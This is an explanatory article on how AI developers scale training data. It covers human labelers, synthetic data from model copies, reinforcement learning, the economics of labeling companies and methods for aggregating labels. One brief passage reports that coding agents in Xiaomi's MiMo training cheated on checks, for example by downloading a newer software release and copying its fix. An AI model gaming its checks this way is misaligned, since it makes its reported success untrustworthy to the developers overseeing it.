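# Scaling AI training with many human labelers and with copies of trained models

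## How people and copied models supply training material

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, and the weights depend on the training material. Much of that material is text that people wrote for other reasons. Later in training, developers need examples of good output and judgements about which outputs are good. A label is any human or machine input that shows a model what good output looks like, and a labeler is a person paid to produce labels. A developer who wants more labels can hire more labelers. Now that models can write and judge text tolerably well, the developer can also have copies of a trained model produce labels.

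### Four ways to train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a large body of text into word fragments called tokens, runs them through the model, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For example, after the words "The capital of France is", training raises the probability of "Paris". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, which is more than any team of labelers could write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the mismatch between continuing a web page and doing what a user asks.

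The simplest remedy is to give the model demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted output. The model learns to imitate them by the same next-token method as before, and this is called supervised fine-tuning. For example, a labeler might write a good two-sentence summary of a news article, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce summaries of that kind.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces its own outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes indirectly from people. A labeler might look at two replies to an angry customer and pick the better one; from many such choices the developer trains a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, and uses its predictions as the reward. Each choice is a comparison, and the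 second model is a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned choices into scores with a formula that closely resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

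If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without a person, so a modest number of comparisons can support much more training. Comparisons also let people teach things that they can recognise but could not demonstrate.

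For some tasks the developer can skip the reward model, because a program can check the answer. The model might make sixteen attempts at an algebra problem whose answer is 42, and the program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in 42 and 0 to the rest. In programming, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No person has to judge each attempt, but people or models still have to supply the problems and the answers or tests. Because the program checks only the result, an attempt that reaches 42 through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

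### The loop

These methods can feed one another, and the resulting loop has five steps.

1. People supply labels.
2. The developer trains a model on them.
3. The developer copies the model by loading the same weights onto more machines. Each running instance is a copy.
4. The copies produce new material and check it. The model that proposes answers is the generator; the checker, which may be a program, a person or another model, accepts or rejects them.
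5. The developer trains the next model on what passed, then starts again with that model.

A round is one pass of generating, checking and training. The training data that a model writes during a round is called generated material, or synthetic data.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, documents much of this process for a current model. Xiaomi's employees contributed real programming requests, outside vendors licensed further tasks, and AI agents (models that can run tools and take many steps) wrote other tasks and many of the tests. A coding agent attempted each programming task four times. An auditing agent then reviewed all four attempts and compared its verdict with the test results to catch tests that passed wrong solutions or failed right ones. Office work rarely has a simple right answer, so an earlier version of MiMo did part of the checking by scoring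 outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Agents sometimes found ways to cheat on checks like these. Some that were told to repair a piece of software downloaded a newer release of it and copied the fix.

Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, sixteen at each of 1,568 tasks. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, which Xiaomi reports cost $2.6 million. That is a large gain for a sum that a mid-sized company could afford, but it comes from a single long run, and a second round might have gained much less.

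The loop can also run with hardly any people. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a model that received only questions, without solutions, tools or a stronger teacher. The model wrote several answers to each question, checked them itself, and trained on the ones it accepted.

Distillation means training a model to directly reproduce the outputs of a stronger model or a slower process. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes training twelve specialist models for areas such as coding and office work, then distilling them into one. Distillation pairs naturally with amplification, which means getting better answers than a single run of the model gives, by adding a person's help, using several copies or allowing longer thinking. If an hour of work by ten copies yields a better answer than one quick attempt, the developer can train the next model to give the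 better answer quickly.

### What another person adds and another copy does not

A new labeler brings knowledge from education and work that the developer did not pay for. A nurse, for example, knows things about hospital wards that may not appear in any training text. Her mistakes will also differ somewhat from another labeler's, so when the two disagree, the developer knows to check their labels.

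Every copy of a trained model has the same weights, so two copies given the same instructions differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. A thousand copies can make a thousand times as many attempts as one, but if the weights contain a false belief about drug doses, every copy starts from it, including those that check the work. Adding copies therefore produces more work from the same knowledge and blind spots, while adding a person may also bring in different knowledge and different errors.

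Even models from rival companies make surprisingly similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 errors that rise and fall in perfect step. For human forecasters it cites earlier work that puts the figure between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula for averages shows what this costs. If *n* judges are equally accurate and every pair of them has error correlation ρ, their average is worth

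$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent ones. At 0.77, a hundred models are worth 1.3. The contrast is probably somewhat overstated, since part of any forecaster's error is plain surprise at how events turned out, which everyone shares, and the human range comes from other studies. The direction is hard to doubt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. These studies compared different models. Copies of a single model should be worse.

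Copies of a model can still supply useful training material. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, concede that a model training on its own output cannot create information it does not already have, but they argue that it may hold knowledge it rarely manages to use. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model can write fifty answers, pick out the best and train on it, and improve without learning any new facts.

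Copies can also get information from outside their weights. Running a program shows whether it works, and looking up a document may supply a fact that was missing from training. This outside information is important because, according to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), models that mainly recycle their own output with no lasting outside signal tend to lose variety and reinforce their errors, while training loops with hard, checkable signals can succeed.

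### From comparing clips to the present mix

The modern use of human comparisons dates from June 2017. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. DeepMind (2017) reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had an obvious formula, from around 900 such answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed a method in which people split tasks too big for them into pieces that trained models can handle.

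InstructGPT applied the same method to language models, and it became the default in OpenAI's service for software developers in January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Working with 40 contractors, Ouyang and colleagues started with a pretrained model, GPT-3, and added demonstrations, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A fairly small amount of human input had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size. The comparison and reinforcement stages could already be repeated in a loop, with people judging each new model's output, but every round needed fresh human labels.

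Automatic answer checking loosened that requirement. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the "reasoning" models that followed, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Developers now combine all of these sources. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create material that represents real office work, and generated more data with its earlier models, including GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists data from people, such as user feedback, and synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that the company never put on the market. Neither company discloses how much of its material is generated, so outsiders cannot tell how far copies have replaced people.

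### Sharpening, expansion, stalling and accelerating

When a model improves after a round, the cause may be sharpening, which makes it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, or expansion, which enables it to solve problems it could not solve before.

To tell them apart, researchers let the model try many times. The solve rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem with solve rate *s*, the chance of at least one success is

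$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in a hundred attempts. If training raises the solve rate but leaves pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, unchanged at large *k*, the model has sharpened. Whether a problem is out of reach depends on the number of attempts, because a model gives every possible text some probability, however small.

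By this test, much of what reinforcement learning achieves looks like sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models on the first attempt but fell behind when both were allowed many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, report an almost pure case of sharpening on hard graph-colouring puzzles, where training raised the solve rate from 12% to 96% but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. They also found that one trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Chance could explain some of these differences, but it alone should not produce more than three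 times as many losses as gains.

However, reinforcement learning does sometimes expand the range of problems a model can solve. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on an artificial language of symbol rewrites, where they could check every step. On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within sixteen attempts because it had learned to combine several elementary steps into valid shortcuts. *KARL* (2026) claims a similar expansion for agents that search for information, as the trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. This evidence is weaker because base models in the other studies often needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

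What the model knew beforehand may explain the conflict. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the effect of later training depends on the base model's state. The rewrite experiment fits that view, since the shortcuts emerged only after suitable pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher can also give a student model reasoning it did not have.

Sharpening can improve a model only up to a limit. If a model can solve 70% of a set of problems given a thousand attempts at each, perfect sharpening raises its single-attempt solve rate to roughly 70%, and more rounds on the same problems add little. The loop then stalls, meaning that the gain per round falls towards zero, as in a run of solve rates such as 40%, 55%, 63%, 67% and 69%.

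A loop accelerates when each equal improvement takes less time than the one before. For example, the first ten points might take twelve months, the next ten eight months, and the ten after that five. Many loops would neither accelerate nor stall, but improve at a steady pace. Acceleration is measured over time and stalling over rounds, so a chart showing both can be confusing. If the first round gains ten points in ten months and the second gains eight points in four months, the gain per round has shrunk, but progress has sped up from one point a month to two.

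## Hiring and organising many human labelers

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A developer in 2026 may want work from thousands of lawyers, doctors and programmers, and often buys it through a labeling company. The developer has to decide what to ask for, whom to accept, how to check the work and how to pay.

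### Choosing what to ask for

Demonstrations are slow to make because the labeler has to do the whole task well, but they can show a model answers it would never have produced by itself. That advantage shrinks as models improve. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for its chat model because the model's own answers were often as good as the ones labelers wrote by hand. Meta put the effort into comparisons instead and collected more than 1.4 million.

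Comparing answers takes much less time than writing one, and a labeler can make several comparisons at once by ranking answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of *n* answers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers yield 36, although 36 choices by one person about one prompt are much less informative than 36 choices about different prompts. But a comparison doesn't record why the labeler preferred an answer. A labeler who cannot tell which of two tax memos is correct will probably pick the one that reads better, and a model trained on many such choices learns to write answers that sound right, whether or not they are correct.

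A rubric requires the labeler to write down the reasons. A school social worker writing one for a report on a struggling pupil might require the report to mention the hearing problem in the medical file and to keep the mother's account separate from the teacher's. Writing a good rubric can take hours, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam. The developer can then use the rubric to score every later attempt at the task, but anything the specialist forgot to include won't be scored.

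Large projects mix these kinds of work. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, workers describe writing rubrics, grading other people's rubrics, writing ideal answers and narrating the steps behind them. Some had to invent "stumpers", requests that the client's model could not handle. Others built imaginary workplaces. Each team got its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and produced a hundred or more documents about a fictional company, such as a mining company thinking of moving into data centres. Another team then used the documents to set tasks that a model working inside the simulated company would fail. This is expensive, but unlike a single question, it can test whether a model finds the one relevant file among a hundred.

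### Generalists or specialists

Generalist labelers cost less than specialists and are easier to find and quicker to replace. They may even be better at judging whether a chatbot's reply is clear or polite, since they resemble its users. Specialists are worth their higher pay on tasks where other people would mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

Demand has shifted towards specialists mainly because models caught up with generalists. Labelers can only correct mistakes they notice, and making a model fail takes a harder request each year. Programming was a partial exception, because a computer can test whether code works. According to 凤凰网, AI companies wanted similar tests for finance, advertising and other work with no objective check, so they paid professionals to write down what a good job looks like. Brendan Foody, the head of the labeling company Mercor, argues in PYMNTS's *Mercor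 Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells that knowledge, but his customers' spending has supported his claim so far.

A weak job market made labelers easier to hire, because many well-educated people were available for part-time work. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates that now also sells training data, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%.

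Some labelers still do simple tasks. One former online tutor in Dzieza's feature plays one-minute recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the labeling company Micro1 pays hundreds of generalists to record themselves handling objects at home, as training data for robots.

### Vetting applicants

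Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site bianet. At that rate, a thousand hires require 50,000 to 100,000 applicants. Giving each a half-hour interview would take human interviewers 25,000 to 50,000 hours, which helps explain why labeling companies use AI to interview applicants. The AI interviewer can ask reasonable questions. Tasha Kozak, a Florida school social worker, recalls in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* that she described a real case and got a detailed follow-up question about the parent.

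It is less clear whether these interviews pick the right people, because talking fluently about one's profession is a different skill from writing a careful rubric. bianet reports that the interviews also assess pace, enunciation and filler words, and that applicants with doctorates see no pattern in who gets through.

When OpenAI hired labelers for InstructGPT, it had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers and write demonstrations, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own flags and rankings. A trial like this costs more per applicant, but it directly tests the work labelers will do. It also favours people who share the researchers' tastes, which matters little for judging whether a contract clause is valid but more for judging which joke is funnier. A sensible compromise is to use the AI interview for the first cut and then give the applicants who pass a paid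 trial of ten real tasks.

### Instructions, known answers and review

Good instructions establish in advance which goal takes priority when two conflict. If a user asks for something harmful, for example, the labeler has to know whether to rate a helpful answer above a refusal. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Without such a rule, two careful labelers can grade the same answer in opposite ways, and the model then learns from contradictory labels.

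Finding gaps in the labeling instructions is cheaper with twenty people than with a thousand. The developer can run a pilot, see where labelers disagree or ask questions, and add worked examples of the awkward cases. When the instructions change later, the developer needs to record which version was used for each label, because old and new labels may contradict each other.

To catch careless work, the project manager mixes in tasks whose answers are already known, without revealing which ones they are. If there are ten of these tasks, each with two possible answers, someone who clicks at random has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. With twenty tasks and a pass mark of sixteen, the chance drops to 0.6%. However, the developer pays for this work without getting new labels, and has to replace the test tasks once labelers start to recognise them.

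Checking work against known answers is a poor fit for demonstrations and rubrics because there are many good ways to write either, so a second specialist has to read them. The manager can still test these reviewers by slipping in a rubric with a deliberate error and seeing who approves it.

Bigger projects divide the work between teams. Kozak's team of 40 writes requests for a model, based on fictional social-work cases with interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers, and another fills in further information. Hundreds of people work on the project. Dividing the work lets each person learn one job quickly, but when a reviewer finds that a request was ambiguous, the person who wrote it may never hear about it.

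How labelers are paid also affects their work. Hourly pay lets them take care, but it rewards slowness, so the company wants to monitor them. Payment per task rewards speed, even when labelers save time by not reading the file. Labeling companies often pay by the hour and set a maximum time per task, which makes their costs predictable and puts the risk of a difficult task on the labeler.

### What the market pays

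Advertised rates vary widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists Mercor jobs at up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported a higher rate for lawyers. But these are maximum rates, and they don't show how many hours people get.

*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives a better idea of typical earnings. It reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day. At $50 an hour, the average contractor would work less than three hours a day, or nearly 19 hours a week.

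Revenue figures need some care because labeling companies tend to quote gross revenue, which includes the money they pass on to labelers, and to annualise it by multiplying the latest month by twelve. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. At June's annualised revenue of $2 billion, that share is $3.7 million a day, close enough to the New York Times number to make both more believable.

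NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that by November Foody was claiming $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, or $3 billion annualised. If contractors still received two-thirds, they got about $167 million that month and Mercor kept about $83 million for its other costs and profit. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors.

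The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training is nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Micro1 is smaller, with $500 million in gross revenue and $150 million to $200 million net, so it pays out 60% to 70% of its gross revenue to others. Inc. Russia says Micro1 keeps that share, but this contradicts its own net figure. If Handshake pays out a similar share, others receive $600 million to $700 million a year from it.

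The older companies publish less. Reuters (2025) reported in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion capital raise* that Surge AI's 2024 revenue was above $1 billion and Scale AI's was $870 million, but both figures are now badly out of date. Scale AI (2026) claimed customer growth when it appointed a new chief executive in July, but gave no revenue figure. It also claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. That number probably includes everyone registered with it, whereas Mercor's 30,000 are people who work in a given week, so the two numbers are a poor way to compare how many specialists each company has at work.

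A developer pays a middleman to find labelers faster, since recruiting and vetting thousands of doctors on its own would take months. The data it gets may not be exclusive, because a middleman such as Micro1 can sell some of its material to several customers, at a gross margin of 80% to 90%.

### A budget for 100,000 tasks

Let *w* be hourly pay, *t* the labeler's hours per task, *r* the reviewer's hours per task, *u* the share of tasks that end in a usable label, and *s* the share of the developer's payment that reaches labelers and reviewers. Then

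$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{w\,(t + r)}{u\,s}$$

The table shows this calculation for two jobs, with *s* set at two-thirds, as at Mercor. The other inputs are reasonable assumptions, since workers in Dzieza's feature and on bianet describe specialist tasks that take several hours and working weeks of about 20 hours.

| | Generalists compare two answers | Specialists write a rubric |
|---|---|---|
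| Labeling time per task | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Average review time per task | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $50 |
| Total hours for 100,000 tasks | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Total pay | $200,000 | $25 million |
| Share of tasks giving a usable label | 90% | 80% |
| Pay per usable label | $2.22 | $312.50 |
| Developer's cost per usable label | $3.33 | $469 |
| Time for 1,000 people at 20 hours a week | half a week | 25 weeks |

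About 200 of the specialists are reviewers, and they are included in the thousand people. After 25 weeks the developer has 80,000 usable rubrics. Getting 100,000 would take about 31 weeks in total and cost $47 million.

The rubrics cost 140 times as much as the comparisons, so each rubric has to be useful many times over. A manager looking for savings will look at the four hours of writing, which account for most of the budget. Review takes only a fifth of the specialists' hours, and the budget omits recruitment.

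### How growth goes wrong

Cutting those four hours to two lowers pay per task from $250 to $150. It also lowers the cost per usable rubric, unless more than half of the rubrics fail review. But reviewers reject a rubric only if they find its faults. A rubric that lacks an important criterion can look complete, and if it passes review, it will reward bad answers for as long as the developer uses it.

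Shorter time limits also make records of how long tasks take less reliable. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, switched off Mercor's time-tracking software while he read instructions, to look faster. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. His records would then make the limit look realistic, and a manager who trusted them might cut it again. A retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described demands rising while time and pay fell.

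These interviews are with a few dozen people, mostly anonymous, and unhappy workers may be more eager to talk. But other reporting describes similar problems. Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026) cites Business Insider's conversations with more than 60 labelers, who could earn thousands of dollars a month but often found the work monotonous and chaotic.

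Sudden changes in team size also cause problems. On bianet, Victoria, a communications specialist, describes a project that tripled its workforce just as it sharply cut the time per task. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she spent most of her time refreshing a screen in the hope of a task. She left after two months. Labelers with good alternatives, whom a developer would most like to keep, can leave soonest. A developer in a hurry still has a reason to expand a team quickly, since the rubric project above would take a little over eight weeks with 3,000 people. But each person would handle about 33 tasks rather than 100, so beginners would do a larger share of the work.

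Projects also stop without warning. One of Mercor's projects paused two days after a writer called Katya joined it, and was cancelled a few days later. Yandex, the Russian search company, ended a two-year-old project by emailing its team of 30. The labelers take what they learned about the task with them, so a developer who restarts the work has to pay for that learning again.

Confusing instructions make all of this worse. In Victoria's project the rubrics kept changing, and some team leaders put notices on their profiles telling people not to message them. Because of secrecy, labelers often know the customer only as "the client" and cannot ask what the work is for. InstructGPT's chat room was a better arrangement, but it served about 40 people and would be much harder to run for 4,000.

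### Labelers who use language models

A labeler under pressure can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text.

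In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) tried to stop crowd workers from using language models to write summaries. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate of use, from about 30%. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use models contained less of the essential information, so a developer who bans chatbots may get work that looks worse.

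More recently, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants recruited from an online research platform admitted using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report this. But survey-takers and crowd workers earn far less than dermatologists and have less to lose if caught, so neither figure applies directly to specialists.

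Specialists also use AI to do their work, at an unknown rate. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. The retail specialist whose time limit fell to three and a half hours switched off her tracking software and asked two chatbots how to change a request so that they could not answer it. She then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

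Her case is less damaging than it seems, because a request that the client's model fails on is useful whoever thought of it. Pasting in a chatbot's rubric or ideal answer is much worse. The developer pays a specialist's wage for a chatbot's output, including its blind spots, and records it as independent human judgement. Known-answer tasks may not reveal the problem if the chatbot gets them right.

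### Complaints and replies

Labeling companies use surveillance to limit cheating. The software that Mercor used on Chris's projects recorded his time to the second and prompted him to confirm he was still working if he did not type for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. The companies say they need monitoring to pay workers accurately and keep out AI-written work. Their concern about cheating is valid, but software that counts thinking as idle time is poorly suited to this work, which is mostly thinking.

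In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier, Scale's platform for labelers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the complaints the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found wrongdoing. Collecting so much material also creates a security risk. After a breach at Mercor exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers, several lawsuits followed and Meta suspended its work with the company.

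Pay is the other main grievance. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. Mercor's explanation was that the new project offered steadier work and allowed more hours. Other contractors are pleased with the money, including Kozak, who earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours of social work. Mercor's spokeswoman responded to the complaint that specialists are training their own replacements by saying that many of them already see AI as inevitable in their field, and that people will not run out of meaningful work.

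Some disputes have reached the courts. bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about workers' employment status, unpaid waiting time, intrusive monitoring and exposure to disturbing material. Surge faces claims of wage theft and of wrongly treating its labelers as contractors. Paying labelers for waiting time would raise costs, but not ruinously. In the rubric budget, one paid hour of waiting for every five hours worked would raise the pay per usable rubric from $312.50 to $375.

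## Measuring label quality and deciding how many labels to buy

In the budget above, a usable comparison costs $3.33 and a usable rubric costs $469. Having a second labeler do the same item roughly doubles the cost. Whether the extra money improves the data depends on how often labelers are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same items.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each labeler answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and one labeler's mistake tells us nothing about whether another will make it too. The developer asks three of them and takes the majority answer. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number of labelers *n* with accuracy *p*, the chance is

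$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each labeler is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time (0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048), and a majority of seven is right 96.7% of the time. Each extra pair of labelers costs the same but adds less accuracy. Going from one labeler to three adds 9.6 points, going from three to five adds 4.6, and going from five to seven adds 2.5. Voting improves accuracy only if labelers are right more often than not. If they are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, so the developer pays three times as much for less accurate labels.

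### When labelers share their mistakes

Real labelers make correlated errors because they read the same confusing question and fall for the same fluent wrong answer. If one labeler's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent labelers has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of ρ between labelers' errors raises this to *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*, so *n* labelers count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is the earlier formula for correlated judges. With ρ = 0.2, five labelers count as 2.8 and ten as 3.6. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is five here, so the hundred people who counted as 4.8 were already close to the limit.

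The effective number measures the precision of an average, but it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that this also depends on how the errors come to be correlated. Suppose two groups of a hundred labelers both have 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2. In the first group, everybody copies a single shared answer on a fifth of the questions and works independently on the rest. Their majority vote is right 96% of the time. In the second group, labelers always work independently, but a sixth of the questions are deceptive. Each labeler gets 88% of the ordinary questions right and only 40% of the deceptive ones. A majority vote of five of these labelers is right 87% of the time, but a vote of all hundred is right only 84% of the time, because a larger vote is more likely to get the deceptive questions wrong.

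*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often people share errors in three large collections of human judgements. Three people judging the emotion in a video clip were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would be. The ratio was also 2.7 for forecasters. It was 39 for people naming the object in a small picture, probably because they are almost always right and their few mistakes occur on the same blurry pictures. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no extra errors, but members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. Team membership may not have been random, but training labelers together and hiding their answers from one another is still a sensible and cheap precaution. Shared errors are a much worse problem in panels of models than among people.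 *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 different models supplied only about two effective votes.

A developer can find out whether more labelers help without estimating ρ. The developer collects nine labels on each of a few hundred items, has trusted specialists take their time determining the right answers, and then measures the majority's accuracy with one, three, five, seven and nine labels. If accuracy levels off after three labels, the rest of the project needs at most three per item.

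### Working out whom to trust

A majority vote gives careful and sloppy labelers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene, working with conflicting patient records, proposed a way to estimate each labeler's reliability and the true answers together. The table shows five labelers' answers to six yes-or-no questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
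| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

1. Start with the majority answers as a first guess at the truth.
2. Score each labeler against that guess. A and B match it on five questions out of six, and C, D and E on four.
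3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to better labelers. A labeler who is right five times for each time wrong multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 5, and one who is right four times for every two wrong multiplies them by 2. On question 6, "no" gets 5 × 5 = 25 and "yes" gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability of "no" is 25/33, or 76%, so the answer flips.
4. Score the labelers again. A and B now match on all six questions, and C, D and E on three, which is no better than guessing. Another pass changes nothing, so the method stops.

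This example is simplified. The full method carries the 76% forward as a probability and gives each labeler a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. The matrix would show that labeler D says "yes" to everything, so D's "yes" gives no information about the true answer. Estimating these matrices takes more data, however. With five possible answers, each labeler's matrix has 20 numbers to estimate, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets. Six questions are also too few to establish that A and B never make mistakes.

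A bigger weakness is the assumption that labelers err independently once the true answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption. If two of three labelers paste in answers from the same chatbot, they always agree and so always form the majority. The method then estimates that both are perfect and that the honest labeler is unreliable. Tasks with known answers are the best protection, because those answers don't come from the labelers.

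### Three reasons for disagreement

Both voting and Dawid–Skene assume that each item has a right answer and that labelers sometimes miss it. This assumption fits careless errors, such as a tired labeler clicking the wrong button. If these errors are random, collecting more labels cancels them out.

Ambiguous instructions cause a different kind of disagreement. If the guide says to prefer "concise" answers, some labelers will penalise anything over a paragraph and others will penalise only repetition. A vote among a hundred labelers finds the more popular reading, which may not be the one the developer meant. The remedy is to rewrite the guide. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites research in which managers often treated all disagreement as labeler error, although low agreement across a whole project more probably means that the task is ambiguous or that the data lacks the information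 needed to answer, and firing labelers fixes neither problem.

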